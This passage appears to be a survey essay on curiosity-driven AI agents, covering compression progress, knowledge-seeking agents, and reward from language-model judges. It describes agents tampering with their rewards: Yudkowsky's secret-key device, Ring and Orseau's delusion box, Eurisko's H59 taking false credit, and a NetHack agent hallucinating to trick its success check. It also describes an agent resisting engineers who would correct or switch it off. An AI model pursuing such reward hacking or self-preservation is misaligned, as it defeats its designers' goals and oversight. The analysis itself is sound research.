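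Much of Schmidhuber's evidence is informal. People don't want to hear a song they have just heard ten times, or one whose rhythm and harmony are completely strange to them. Listeners who have studied Arnold Schoenberg's twelve-tone music tend to like it more than those who haven't. When Schmidhuber learned to juggle as an adult, he saw himself grinning in the mirror whenever he made progress. He also made drawings from simple geometric rules and reports that people who understand the rules tend to appreciate the drawings more.

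Almost any example would fit the theory, so these give it little support. If a listener dislikes a song, its patterns may be too familiar or too hard to learn, and we can't tell which without separately measuring what the listener can compress. The best evidence Schmidhuber cites is an experiment by Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi, in which a measure of information gain explained certain patterns of human visual attention better than some earlier approaches. That supports a related measure for where people look, but it doesn't show that the theory explains jokes. Schmidhuber himself calls for going beyond anecdotes, and proposes asking people to rate their enjoyment while they learn to predict sequences of events, to see whether it peaks when their predictions improve fastest.

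Even if Schmidhuber is right about people, a designer needs it to be true that an agent built to compress data will make great discoveries. Newton's law shows only that a great discovery can compress data. Schmidhuber assumes that a better explanation of the past can only help with future tasks, and he explicitly sets aside the possibility that curiosity does harm.

### Choosing what to study next

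An agent can calculate each of these rewards only after it has done the learning. Herrmann and Schmidhuber argue that this makes the rewards unsuitable for deciding what to study, because a system that generates its own tasks has to choose among them before putting in the effort. Trying everything to see what works would take too much effort, and a language model trained indiscriminately on its own output can deteriorate.

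Past progress can sometimes guide the choice. Schmidhuber imagines a world of boxes in which every red box contains a new pattern that is easy to learn and every blue box contains noise. An agent rewarded for progress will learn to open the next red box, although it has never seen what is inside. Herrmann and Schmidhuber ask what an agent can infer when it has no clue like colour and knows only how its progress has gone so far.

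They define the interestingness of an object as the compression progress the agent can expect if it puts in more effort. The agent adds the new object to its compressed history and looks for a shorter description of the two together. The object may be random, or it may contain a pattern of its own. Best of all, it may reveal a pattern in what the agent already knew. If k is the length of the shortest description found so far and K is the length of the shortest one that exists, then

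expected future progress = k − E[K | progress so far]

No program can calculate K for every object, so the expectation depends on a prior, an assumption about which objects are likely. Herrmann and Schmidhuber compare three priors, using a monkey at a keyboard to explain them. Under the length prior, the monkey types the object itself, so short objects are more likely. Under the algorithmic prior, it types a program that produces the object, so objects with short descriptions are more likely. The speed prior also penalises programs that take a long time to run.

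### The time since the last breakthrough

Suppose the last breakthrough came with a model of m bits, and the agent has since considered models of up to t bits without another. Herrmann and Schmidhuber call t − m the stagnation length. They prove that under the length and algorithmic priors

probability of another breakthrough ≈ 2^−(t − m)

so each further bit of stagnation halves the chance. The size and number of earlier breakthroughs hardly matter. This contrasts with many practical methods, including that of Oudeyer and colleagues, which go by how large the latest improvement was.

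Expected progress depends heavily on the prior. For an object whose shortest known description is 500 bits, with t = 100, the expected saving from another breakthrough is about 2 bits under the length prior and about 200 under the algorithmic prior. A breakthrough is also about 400 times as likely under the algorithmic prior, so the expected progress is about 40,000 times as large. Under the speed prior, expected progress is practically zero.

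The approximation leaves out a factor that can grow as a power of the object's length. For an object of 1,000 bits, even the first power is a factor of 1,000, which would cancel about ten bits of stagnation, so we can conclude little about short pauses from the theorem. Stagnation length is measured in bits, and Herrmann and Schmidhuber convert it into running time using the Busy Beaver function, the largest number of steps that a program of a given length can take before it stops. This function grows faster than any function a computer can calculate, and most of the running times in the theory are physically impossible.

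They therefore checked the pattern on three very simple kinds of computer, each of which can in principle run any program. They ran every program up to a certain size, for at most 100,000 steps:

| System | How it works | Programs run |
|---|---|---|
| 2-Tag | Repeatedly deletes two symbols from the front of a string and adds others at the end | about 120 million |
| Rule 110 | Updates a row of on/off cells by a fixed rule about neighbours | about 34 million |
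| Brainfuck | A programming language with eight instructions, of which the experiment used seven | about 2.3 billion |

A slower program was sometimes shorter than all the faster programs that produced the same output, and finding it counted as a breakthrough. In all three systems, the longer it had been since the last breakthrough, the less compression remained to be found on average. The algorithmic prior again gave the most optimistic estimates. The speed prior's estimates were less pessimistic than in the theory, especially for Rule 110.

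These results make it more plausible that recent progress is a useful sign at realistic running times. But the programs were tiny (at most 11 instructions in Brainfuck and 25 bits in Rule 110), and the experiments involved no learning agent, so they don't show that an agent would learn more by following the rule. An agent that followed it would abandon any problem where progress comes only after a long period without any. Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that such cases exist, though they are rare under their priors.

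They also doubt that the priors describe every domain well. Weather and living things seem to contain many layers of regularities, so a long history of discoveries should predict future progress in those domains better than the latest discovery alone. *Position*, the version of the paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes the link between past and future progress as "highly sensitive to the underlying distribution of objects".

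### Measuring progress in practice

Testing two compressors on the whole history takes longer as the history grows. An agent that did this after each of a million observations would make about a trillion predictions. Schmidhuber notes that the early implementations looked at only part of the history for this reason. The shortcut weakens the formula's protection, because an agent that gets better at recent data while forgetting older data may earn a reward for a change that is a net loss over the whole history.

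The reward can also arrive long after the actions that led to it, because the agent keeps acting while it trains and tests the new compressor. It then has to work out which actions earned the reward. Herrmann and Schmidhuber describe the same difficulty with training data. When a model improves after many batches of examples, it is very hard to tell which examples were responsible. Training a second model to forecast progress still takes a lot of computation, because measuring how much a single task teaches may take a full round of training. The forecasts also go out of date, because a task that taught the agent a lot earlier may teach it nothing now.

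Learning progress depends on both the learner and the world. If a designer replaces the agent's network with a better one, the agent starts getting rewards for patterns that were too hard to learn and stops getting them for easy ones. A large reward may therefore mean that the agent has found something important, or only that it started out knowing very little.

### Patterns nobody needs

An agent can make real compression progress without learning anything people want to know. For example, it might watch a screen that shows a new wallpaper pattern every minute. Each pattern is regular and unfamiliar, so the agent makes a small discovery and earns a reward every time. A powerful compressor would eventually learn the rules that generate the patterns, and the rewards would stop. A weaker one might have to learn each pattern separately and could go on earning rewards indefinitely. The agent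 would keep watching the screen much as an agent rewarded for surprise keeps watching noise, except that it would be learning. Looks (2010), in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, makes the general point, which he credits to Rayhawk, that not everything interesting by Schmidhuber's definition is interesting to humans.

One remedy is to have a language model judge what people would find interesting. Herrmann and Schmidhuber grant that this has worked in practice but doubt it will always help the learner. People and machines start with different knowledge and learn in different ways, so data that would teach a person something may teach the machine nothing. A language model also has no special ability to predict which data it could learn to compress.

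## Arguments about an agent that values only understanding

The wallpaper screen shows an agent only patterns that someone else put there. An agent that can build things could get much more reward from a machine that hides a pattern and then reveals it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on the risks of advanced AI at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), raised this objection with Schmidhuber at the Singularity Summit conference in October 2009.

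The objection concerns an agent that values only understanding. Others have been more hopeful about such an agent. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau have argued that it would not feed itself false observations, and Elon Musk has argued that it would keep humanity alive because it would find people interesting. All of these arguments are about which behaviour would best serve the agent's values. They apply to an agent capable enough to find that behaviour, and they are not predictions of what a particular training method would produce.

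### The secret-key objection

The New Atlantis (2009) reported on Schmidhuber's talk as he gave it. He described a robot in a dark room, which is bored because it can already compress everything it observes. Music would give it something to discover. Yudkowsky recalls what followed in MIRI's *AI Alignment* (2016), an abridged transcript of one of his own talks. When the audience could ask questions, he agreed that science helps to compress observations but suggested something that would earn far more: a device that encrypts a stream of 1s and 0s and then reveals the key. The argument has four premises:

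1. The agent's reward is the number of bits by which learning shortens the description of its history.
2. Without the key, the encrypted stream looks random to the agent, which has to store it bit by bit.
3. With the key, the agent can describe the stream in very few bits, provided the original data were regular.
4. The agent can produce such streams, and have their keys revealed, as often as it likes and at little cost.

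If all four are true, the agent gets more reward from building these devices than from doing science. The device has to choose the key at random and hide it, because the agent would have nothing to discover if it already knew the key.

Suppose the key has 256 bits and the device encrypts a string of 8 million 1s. At first, the agent needs about 8 million bits to store the result. Once it has the key, it can instead store the key and an instruction to encrypt 8 million 1s. If the agent's compressor already contains the encryption program, this takes about 256 bits plus a few dozen for the instruction. The reward is almost 8 million bits, compared with about 980 for noticing that a sequence of 1,000 bits alternated. The device then picks a new key and starts again. A scientific discovery that saved a billion bits would earn as much as 125 rounds, and an ordinary laptop can encrypt 8 million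 bits (one megabyte) in a fraction of a second.

Yudkowsky argues more generally that a designer considering what a reward will encourage tends to think of good activities that earn it. The agent searches a larger set of possibilities and has no reason to prefer the ones the designer had in mind. Schmidhuber's examples show that science and art can earn the reward, but the designer also needs to rule out worse activities that would earn more.

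The fourth premise is the most open to doubt for present-day systems. A robot that can only open boxes people have filled cannot build the device. The premise becomes more plausible as agents get better at programming, since the whole device could be a short computer program.

### What computing time costs

Looks analysed a similar objection by Steve Rayhawk. Rayhawk's example uses a pseudorandom number generator, a program that turns a short random string, called a seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The generator produces a sequence of 2ⁿ bits from a seed of n bits. The agent has to store the whole sequence until it learns the seed. After that, it needs to store only the generator and about n bits. Increasing n can make the reward arbitrarily large.

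Rayhawk criticised Schmidhuber's theory as an account of people, most of whom would find this kind of progress very dull, while Yudkowsky criticised the formula as a goal for a machine. A defender could answer Rayhawk by granting that people care about things besides compression, but that would not answer Yudkowsky, because a machine that followed the formula would have no other standard.

Looks argues that the objection depends on how the agent weighs the length of a description against the time needed to run it, and on which descriptions the agent can find. His reasoning also applies to the secret key. If running time doesn't count against a description, the agent can store roughly the first 256 bits of the encrypted stream, with an instruction to try every key until one reproduces them and then use that key for the rest. This description is about as short as the one that contains the key,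 so the agent gains almost nothing when the device reveals the key, and the objection no longer applies.

One of Schmidhuber's versions adds the logarithm of the running time to a description's length. Under this measure, searching through 2²⁵⁶ keys adds about 256 bits, and testing each key adds about 8 more. With the stored part of the stream, the total is about 520 bits. The total for the description that contains the key is about 280 bits: 256 for the key and 23 for the time it takes to produce 8 million bits. The agent therefore earns about 240 bits for learning the key.

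But an agent with limited resources can't carry out the search, which would take more than 10⁵¹ years at a billion billion keys per second. Until the device reveals the key, the agent's only usable description is the stream itself, so the full reward returns. The table leaves out the fixed length of the encryption program.

| Agent's situation | Bits before it learns the key | Bits after | Reward in bits |
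|---|---|---|---|
| Computing time is free | about 256 | about 256 | about 0 |
| Cost includes the logarithm of running time | about 520 | about 280 | about 240 |
| The agent cannot carry out the search | about 8 million | about 256 | about 8 million |

The last case is the one that matters, because Schmidhuber's principle is meant for agents that can't search through every seed. An agent with unlimited computing time would need curiosity much less, since it could look for the shortest description of everything it had observed without waiting for a clue.

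For the middle case, Looks calculates a smaller saving from learning the seed, at most about log n bits, or 8 bits for a 256-bit seed. This assumes a sequence of 2ⁿ bits, which takes so long to write out that searching for the seed adds little to the total time. A stream of only 8 million bits is quick to produce once the agent has the key, so the key saves much more. Even 240 bits per key could be attractive, because the formula subtracts nothing when a new encrypted stream arrives. A device that revealed one key per second would give the agent about 860,000 bits an hour.

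Rayhawk's example is also weaker than the secret key because his sequence is so long. An agent that can store 2ⁿ bits could try all the seeds in about n × 2ⁿ steps. For a sequence of 8 million bits, n is 23, and a laptop could finish the search within seconds. A long key with a much shorter output doesn't have this weakness.

### Rewarding progress only on important data

Looks proposes that the designer decide beforehand which data matter. Progress on the output of a random number generator would earn nothing, while progress on knowledge in books or images of human faces would earn something. He calls this weighted compression progress and concedes that it is less elegant than the original. He doesn't give a formula, but one way to write it is

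reward = Σ_i w_i × (bits saved on data of kind i)

where w_i is the importance of data of kind i. With a weight of 0 for the encrypted stream, the agent has no reason to build the device.

The designer still has to say when the weights apply. Suppose the device encrypts a library instead of a string of 1s. If the weight depends on what the data look like before the agent understands them, the encrypted library looks like noise and earns nothing. But a real signal that looked like noise until someone found the pattern would also earn nothing, and the reward was meant for finding such patterns. If the weight depends on what the agent finds, the encrypted library counts as books. The agent can then gain reward by encrypting books it hasn't yet read, because without the key it can't even use the ordinary regularities of English to shorten them.

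The weights also bring back some of the values that the reward was meant to replace. A reward for compression progress is attractive because nobody has to list the things worth understanding, but the weights are such a list. Choosing them is still less work than specifying a task reward for every problem, because the designer doesn't have to say what the agent should conclude about faces or books. But deciding that faces matter and wallpaper doesn't is a judgment about what people care about, and an agent can exploit a mistake in the weights just as it can exploit one in a task reward. The weights also don't determine how the agent should treat the people whose faces it studies.

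Looks suggests that people also differ from the formula in how they discount delayed rewards. Much evidence indicates that they value a reward r that arrives after a delay t at about r/(1 + t), which is called hyperbolic discounting. With t in days, a person offered 60 now or 100 a day later values the later reward at 50 and takes the 60. If both rewards are ten days further away, they are worth about 5.5 and 8.3, and the person prefers the larger one. An agent with the usual discount factor γ never reverses its preference in this way. Looks proposes that people get the most pleasure from art that limits how quickly they can enjoy it, because they would otherwise use up the reward too soon. He tests neither this idea nor the weighting.

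### Has Schmidhuber answered?

Yudkowsky doesn't report how Schmidhuber replied at the conference, and neither does Looks, though his paper thanks both Rayhawk and Schmidhuber for discussions. Schmidhuber still defends compression progress seventeen years after the talk. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) discuss a related complaint, that a measure of interest based only on past compression doesn't account for what the data are about. They reply that taking content into account is like choosing a prior. An agent that knows a string contains a lot of noise can expect its progress to stop early, and one that recognises a mathematical proof can expect progress to continue.

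This reply helps an agent predict where it will make progress, but the secret-key objection doesn't depend on a wrong prediction. An agent that understands the device knows that the key is coming and that learning it will save 8 million bits, so a better prior would make the device more attractive. Herrmann and Schmidhuber's practical advice, to track how recently an agent has made substantial progress, would have the same effect, since the device produced a breakthrough a moment ago and is about to produce another. Unlike a prior, which affects only how likely progress is, Looks's weights affect how much it is worth.

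### An agent that rules out possible worlds

Orseau, in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), proposed an agent that values understanding without measuring compression. It needs no teacher, and its only goal is to explore its world completely. He based it partly on AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every environment a computer program could produce and that no real computer can run exactly. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), define the knowledge-seeking agent as follows:

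1. Every possible environment is a program q that responds to the agent's actions with observations. The agent starts by giving each program a probability ρ(q).
2. Each observation rules out the programs that would have produced a different one.
3. After a history h of actions and observations, ρ(h) is the total starting probability of the programs that remain.
4. The agent's utility, the quantity it tries to maximise, is u(h) = −ρ(h), measured a fixed number of steps in the future.

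Suppose the agent considers 1,000 programs equally likely. At first none has been ruled out, so ρ(h) is 1 and the utility is −1. An observation that only half the programs would have produced raises the utility to −0.5. If the agent identifies the true program, the utility reaches −0.001, the highest value possible. An observation that every remaining program predicts leaves the utility unchanged, so the agent looks for observations that would rule out some of the programs.

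This definition works poorly when observations are noisy. Each program fixes all of its observations in advance, including those that look to the agent like coin tosses. Every toss therefore rules out about half of the remaining programs, however many tosses the agent has already watched. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) describes agents that seek entropy in this way and warns that noise distracts them from identifying their environment.

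Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, use expected information gain instead. The agent can now consider random environments, so it no longer seeks out flips of a coin it knows to be fair. Orseau and colleagues prove that the agent doesn't treat noise as information and report that it behaved as expected in various toy experiments.

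*AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demonstration of such agents, explains that they are appealing because knowledge seems more objective than a reward someone has made up, at least once the designer has chosen the possible environments and their starting probabilities. But if the designer gives most of the starting probability to environments that differ only in the colour of the sky, the agent will spend most of its effort on the sky.

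The ideal agent would be only weakly drawn to the secret-key device. Once it has seen enough of the stream to rule out every key but one, learning the key gives it no new information. As in the first row of the table, the agent avoids the trap because it has unlimited computing power. A real system could only approximate this agent, and might still gain a lot of information from the key.

### The delusion box

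Ring and Orseau ask what would happen if an agent could choose its own observations. They imagine a delusion box between the agent and the world. At each step the agent acts on the world and gives the box a program, which can change the next observation from the world before the agent receives it. Initially the box changes nothing. The box represents any shortcut by which a real agent might control its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward, so using it is a form of reward tampering.

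They compare the knowledge-seeking agent with agents that have other goals. An agent that maximises reward programs the box to show it the highest possible reward, which is 1. If the agent expects an average reward of r̄ without the box, it will use the box at the latest when

probability that the box exists > 1 / (2 − r̄)

For r̄ = 0.5, this threshold is two thirds. An agent designed to achieve a goal uses the box to make it look as if the goal has been achieved. An agent designed to predict correctly uses it to replace its observations of the world with a sequence it can predict. That sequence satisfies the agent, whereas Schmidhuber's robot gets bored in the dark room.

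The knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing from these tricks. Suppose 100 of its 1,000 equally likely programs contain a delusion box. If the agent uses the box to replace everything it would otherwise observe, all 100 produce the same observations, so it can learn at most that it is in one of them, for a utility of −0.1. If it observes the world instead, it may identify the program it is in, for a utility of −0.001. Ring and Orseau conclude that the agent would not consistently use the box, which does not rule out occasional use.

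Ring and Orseau present their conclusions as "statements" with supporting "arguments", not proofs. Their argument about the box concerns an agent that already knows how the environment works, and they expect a learning agent to behave similarly. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) describes the formal arguments about the other agents as incomplete proofs. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that the agent may prefer the world's observations, provided the program in the box can't generate all observations at random with equal probability. If it could, the original knowledge-seeking agent might fill its own senses with noise. The agent that Orseau and colleagues designed for random environments should not do this, since it doesn't count noise as information.

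Ring and Orseau's ideal agent can immediately work out what any program in the box will do. A real agent often has to run a program to find out, and the result can be informative, for example if the program searches for prime numbers. The agent could also program the box to take random bits from the world as a hidden key, output a few million encrypted bits, and then reveal the key. If its reward were compression progress, it would earn the full amount without looking at anything else. Ring and Orseau's argument would not rule this out, because it depends on the agent having nothing to learn from its own program.

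### What this leaves open about people's safety

Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, because it stays interested in the real world. That would solve one problem, since an agent that retreats into a delusion box does no useful work for its designer. But people matter to the agent's utility, −ρ(h), only as a source of observations, and it has no term that rewards their well-being or penalizes harm to them.

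The knowledge-seeking agent also has a reason to protect itself. In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau allow the environment to rewrite the agent's program. Under certain conditions, the best behaviour for an agent that maximises reward is then the same as for an agent whose only goal is to survive. Once the delusion box gives the reward-maximising agent the highest reward at every step, it only has to stay as it is. Survival alone can't satisfy the knowledge-seeking agent, because it teaches the agent nothing. But the agent must still prevent the environment, including any engineer who wants to correct it or switch it off, from changing its program, because otherwise it couldn't go on choosing informative actions.

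Orseau and colleagues show that their version avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, but these are traps for the agent itself. It has reason to avoid an irreversible action that would cut it off from further knowledge, but much less reason to avoid one that kills people about whom it expects to learn nothing more, or whom it could study just as well from records.

Thorough exploration can be dangerous to the explorer too. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents that learn from reward and are guaranteed to approach optimal behaviour in any computable environment. They proved that, under an assumption about the environment, such an agent will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated. To be sure of finding the best policy in any environment, it has to keep trying actions it has avoided, and one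 of them may be fatal. The theorem is about agents that seek reward rather than understanding, and it doesn't directly cover bystanders, but an agent that tried everything would also be dangerous to them.

### Musk's argument that people are interesting

When Musk launched his AI company xAI in July 2023, he argued that the safest AI would be a maximally curious one that tries to understand the universe. He thought a world with people is much more interesting than one without them, so he expected such an AI to be on humanity's side. The argument depends on three premises: the AI values whatever is most interesting, people are more interesting than the alternatives, and an AI that finds people interesting will preserve them.

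The writer Scott Alexander replied in *Contra the xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He liked the spirit of the proposal, because he values curiosity and is uneasy about building one culture's morality into an AI. But he pointed out that scientists' fascination with fruit flies rarely benefits the flies. He argued that an AI curious about human flourishing would eventually know a lot about it and want to learn something else. Even while still interested in people, it might find it more efficient to dissect some of them and simulate the rest than to leave society intact. It might also be interested in the wrong things. Alexander imagines an AI that finds fingerprints the most unpredictable part of a person and therefore grows human fingers in vats.

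Alexander's point about boredom applies to both compression progress and information gain, because an agent that values either one loses interest in anything it has fully understood. Musk's best reply would be that humanity is never fully understood, because people keep inventing new technologies, languages and institutions. Herrmann and Schmidhuber's suggestion that living things contain many layers of regularities supports this reply.

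But even if an agent could never finish learning about people, it might prefer to study something else. Musk compares a world with people to one without them. A curious agent with enough power would compare people with everything else it could make from the same materials, including other kinds of creatures. If its curiosity were a reward for compression progress, it would also compare them with the secret-key device, which needs no food and supplies 8 million bits per key.

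### Does interest imply welfare, freedom or large numbers?

If people were the most interesting thing available, the agent would want to keep some of them alive, but perhaps not many. A random sample of 10,000 people is enough to estimate how common a trait is to within about one percentage point, with 95% confidence. A sample of a million narrows the margin to a tenth of a point, and the other eight billion people would add very little. Some subjects, such as the growth of cities or the spread of a rumour, require large populations. An agent interested in these would have a reason to keep many people alive, but it could learn as much from a crowded and miserable population as from a prosperous one.

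Being interesting gives people even less protection against suffering. An agent that wants to know what hunger does to a society can learn most by comparing a hungry society with a well-fed one, and it can be more confident about cause and effect if it chooses at random which society goes hungry. Human scientists accept rules against such experiments because they care about something besides the results. An agent that values only understanding would follow those rules only if breaking them would reduce what it could learn, for example because people would stop cooperating.

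The argument that such an agent would leave people free is somewhat better. People who make their own choices produce discoveries and works of art that a captive population might never produce, so controlling everyone would destroy much of what there was to learn. This gives the agent a reason to leave some societies alone, like the control group in an experiment, but not all of them. According to the 2015 paper on knowledge-seeking agents, the information-seeking agent even learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take. An agent that wants to know what would happen if it intervened in human affairs has a reason to try at least some interventions.

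Musk could reply that he means what people find interesting, and that nobody would want to watch a machine reveal keys forever. That definition would exclude the device, but it would also make the goal depend on human judgment again, as Looks's weights do. Herrmann and Schmidhuber consider it possible that all general intelligences will eventually agree on what is interesting. Even if they do, people also find wars, murders and natural disasters interesting, so an agent that shared human interests might prefer an eventful history to a peaceful one.

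## Rewards for discoveries that a judge finds interesting

Formulas such as compression progress leave out what people care about, and fixes such as Looks's weights add human judgment back piece by piece. A designer can instead drop the formula and let a judge decide what is interesting. The judge may be a person, a set of scoring rules in a program, or a language model (a judge model). The reward is then only as good as the judge, and an agent may find it easier to influence the verdict than to discover something.

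### The heuristic that took the credit

Eurisko was an early program that scored its own discoveries. Douglas Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes how it used heuristics, or rules of thumb, in eight fields, including number theory, chip design and naval war games. The program kept a record for everything it worked with, including a number called Worth, between 0 and 1,000, that rose or fell with experience. In a war game about futuristic fleets, for example, the energy gun's Worth started at 500. It fell to 100 after dozens of simulated battles showed that a ship could buy enough armour to make the gun harmless. Eurisko's fleets won the game's national tournament in 1981 and, after the organisers changed the rules, again in 1982.

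Eurisko treated its heuristics like any other concept, so one heuristic could examine, change or create another. Each heuristic also had a Worth, which rose when it led to fruitful changes and fell when it wasted computing time, so the program had to track which heuristic deserved credit for what. The journalist George Johnson reports that each concept had a record of its creator, which was always Lenat at first but was more and more often a heuristic as Eurisko ran.

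One of the heuristics that Eurisko wrote, H59, soon had almost the highest Worth possible. Lenat could not see why until he watched it run. Whenever Eurisko made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, though it had discovered nothing itself. The heuristics could change Eurisko's code, including any safeguard Lenat might add, so he moved a small part of the program to where they could not change it.

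This would now be called reward tampering. Simulated battles determined what the energy gun was worth, but a heuristic's Worth depended on a record that heuristics could edit. Although Eurisko had no neural network and did not train on Worth as a modern agent trains on reward, it preferred to run heuristics with higher Worth, so a heuristic with undeserved credit would get more chances to run.

### The case for a learned judge

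Lenat wrote the scoring rules himself, whereas Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, propose using a language model. As with the screen of wallpaper patterns, the difficulty is that an agent looking only for tasks it can learn will find endless variations on tasks it already knows. Fetching two stones after learning to fetch one may bring measurable progress and still be a waste of time. Zhang and colleagues argue that a language model can recognise interesting tasks that nobody has managed to define, because it has trained on much of what people have written about what they find worthwhile or dull.

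OMNI measures learning progress to find tasks that the agent can currently learn, and a language model picks out the interesting ones. The agent gets its reward for succeeding at these tasks, not for being interesting. Choosing tasks this way worked better than choosing them at random or by learning progress alone.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber object that what teaches a person may not teach a machine. OMNI partly meets this objection, because it checks the agent's own progress as well as asking the judge. Their doubt about unexplored subjects is harder to answer. The judge is most reliable on subjects that people have already written about, where there is least left to discover. An agent meant to keep discovering things will eventually reach areas where people have no intuitions, and Herrmann and Schmidhuber see no clear reason to expect a language model to tell a promising direction from a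 dead end there.

### Turning a judge's preferences into a reward

In OMNI, the judge only chooses the tasks. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) went further and trained agents to maximise a reward derived from a language model's judgements. They used NetHack, a 1987 game in which the player explores a dungeon that is different every time. The goal is to fetch an amulet from the bottom and return to the surface, but agents do this far too rarely to learn from it. Researchers usually reward the game score instead, which is also a proxy. Dharna and colleagues report that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed on the early levels and killed monsters repeatedly.

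NetHack shows a short text message on 10% to 20% of its screens, such as "The door opens." Motif turns these messages into a reward:

1. An existing agent plays the game at different stages of its training, and the researchers collect about 10 million observations. No record of its actions or rewards is needed.
2. A language model, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, compares 500,000 pairs of messages. It first summarises what it knows about NetHack, then chooses the message that suggests better play or answers that neither is better.
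3. A small neural network learns to give each message a number r that agrees with these choices.
4. A new agent plays the game and earns a reward based on r, alone or together with the task reward.

The third step uses a standard formula for preferences. For messages a and b, the network's probability that the language model prefers a is

P(a preferred to b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

If a's number is 2 higher than b's, this probability is about 88%. Training adjusts the numbers until the probabilities fit the language model's choices as well as possible. When the language model prefers neither message, training pushes the probability towards 50%.

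The agent doesn't receive r directly. Klissarov and colleagues first rescale it, so that the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, and then apply a threshold and a penalty for repetition:

intrinsic reward = r(message) / N(message)³ if r(message) ≥ ε, and otherwise 0

N is the number of times the message has appeared in the current episode. The threshold ε is the median, so the less promising half of messages earns nothing, which reduces the effect of the judge's mistakes. A message's second appearance earns an eighth of the first reward, and its third earns a twenty-seventh. Even if the message repeated forever, its rewards would total only about 1.2 times the first.

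The penalty was essential. Without it, the reward kept drawing agents towards armour and weapons. The agents had no action for using such objects in the researchers' version of the game, and they got stuck in endless loops. The language model's advice was sensible for human players of NetHack, who can use these objects, but wrong for the agents.Since the agents were training on the judge's score, this one piece of bad advice was enough to ruin their play.

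With the penalty in place, agents trained only on Motif's reward scored higher in the game than agents trained on the score itself. They fought more, gained more experience and survived longer. They also treated the player's pet more as people would. Killing the pet earns points, and agents trained on the score did so 99.4% of the time, compared with about 33% for agents trained on Motif's reward. This is good evidence that a language model can supply useful common sense, at least for a well-known game that its training data describe.

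### Hallucinating the goal

Klissarov and colleagues also combined Motif's reward with a task reward on a much harder problem. The agent earned a reward of 50 for finding the Oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations. Klissarov and colleagues report that the agent with the combined reward succeeded in about 30% of its attempts, while Dharna and colleagues reported 40% in 2026.

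When the researchers watched it play, they saw that it almost never left the first level. It had learned a different way to succeed:

1. The agent stays alive for thousands of turns until it meets a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen.
2. It kills the mold and eats the corpse, which makes its character hallucinate. Other monsters now appear as random characters from elsewhere in the game.
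3. It finds a monster and stays near it without fighting back, even if the monster attacks.
4. If the agent survives long enough, the monster eventually looks like the Oracle. The program that checks for success detects an Oracle next to the agent and declares the task complete.

The loophole was in the task reward, which depended on how a nearby character looked. The agent changed the input to the success check, much as Ring and Orseau's imagined agent uses a delusion box to make its goal appear achieved. It didn't fool the language model, whose judgments had been fixed before training began.

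Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition, where two rewards that lead to acceptable behaviour separately produce bad behaviour together. The agent learned to survive and fight from Motif's reward, and the task reward led it to use those skills to exploit the loophole. With the weights in their experiment, finding the Oracle earned 10 × 50 = 500, while a message one standard deviation above average earned 0.1 on its first appearance, so the judge's preferences hardly mattered once the agent had found the trick.

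The name makes the task reward sound safer than it was. Agents trained on it alone never learned to hallucinate, but they also made no meaningful progress towards the real Oracle. This shows that the task reward had a loophole that was hard to reach. Dharna and colleagues similarly conclude that a more capable search may expose a flaw that weaker methods never found. Klissarov and colleagues' comparison of judges fits this reading. Agents trained with the largest version of Llama 2 as the judge completed the Oracle task much more consistently than those trained with the two smaller versions, and with the standard prompt, completing it meant hallucinating.

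### A reworded prompt and a corrected task

Klissarov and colleagues then reworded the language model's prompt. They replaced "descriptions" with "messages", asked the model to comment on uncertainty, and asked which message was more likely to show improvement with respect to the goal. They did not mention hallucination or the Oracle. An agent trained on the resulting reward, again together with the task reward, went down through the dungeon and looked for the real Oracle.

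The rewording stopped the behaviour but left the loophole in place. It changed some of the language model's preferences, which changed the fitted reward and then what the agent learned. Nobody could have predicted from reading the two prompts which one would lead to hallucination. The prompts made no significant difference on the ordinary task of maximising the game score, so testing the new wording there would not have revealed its effect either. A designer who finds a prompt that works has little reason to expect it to work in another game or with another language model.

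Correcting the success check was a more dependable fix. In a version of the task called oracle-sober, the agent succeeds only if it is not hallucinating when it stands next to the Oracle. Agents with both rewards could still solve this version, though less often than the original. Motif's reward therefore helped with the intended task as well as with the trick, but less than the original success rate suggested. The correction was possible because someone had watched the agent play and because the game records whether a character is hallucinating.

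Other changes to the prompt show how literally the reward can follow the judge's instructions. When Klissarov and colleagues told the language model to prefer agents that engage in combat, the agents killed 150% more monsters than with a prompt that gave no such advice. The reward also began to favour attacking the player's own pet, which had ranked among the worst actions under the standard prompt. The judge also generally preferred longer messages, though the prompt didn't ask for this. An agent in NetHack has limited scope to exploit this bias because it can't write the messages, but a language model that writes the text a judge reads has much more.

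### Puzzles with false labels

A program called ACES put a language model in that position. Pourcel, Colas and colleagues (2023), in *Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models*, wanted a large and varied collection of programming puzzles that were hard but solvable. Each puzzle is a short Python program that tests whether a proposed answer is correct. ACES sorts the puzzles by the programming skills they require, using a list of 20 skills and about 21,700 possible combinations. It builds the collection in a loop:

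1. ACES picks a combination of skills at random and takes three existing puzzles from the nearest combinations that already have some.
2. A language model, the generator, receives these examples and writes new puzzles that are supposed to need the chosen skills.
3. Another language model tries to solve each puzzle 50 times. ACES discards any puzzle that it never solves and gives the others a difficulty score of 100 × (1 − success rate).
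4. A language model acting as labeller decides which skills the puzzle needs. ACES files the puzzle under that combination, where it can serve as an example for later ones.

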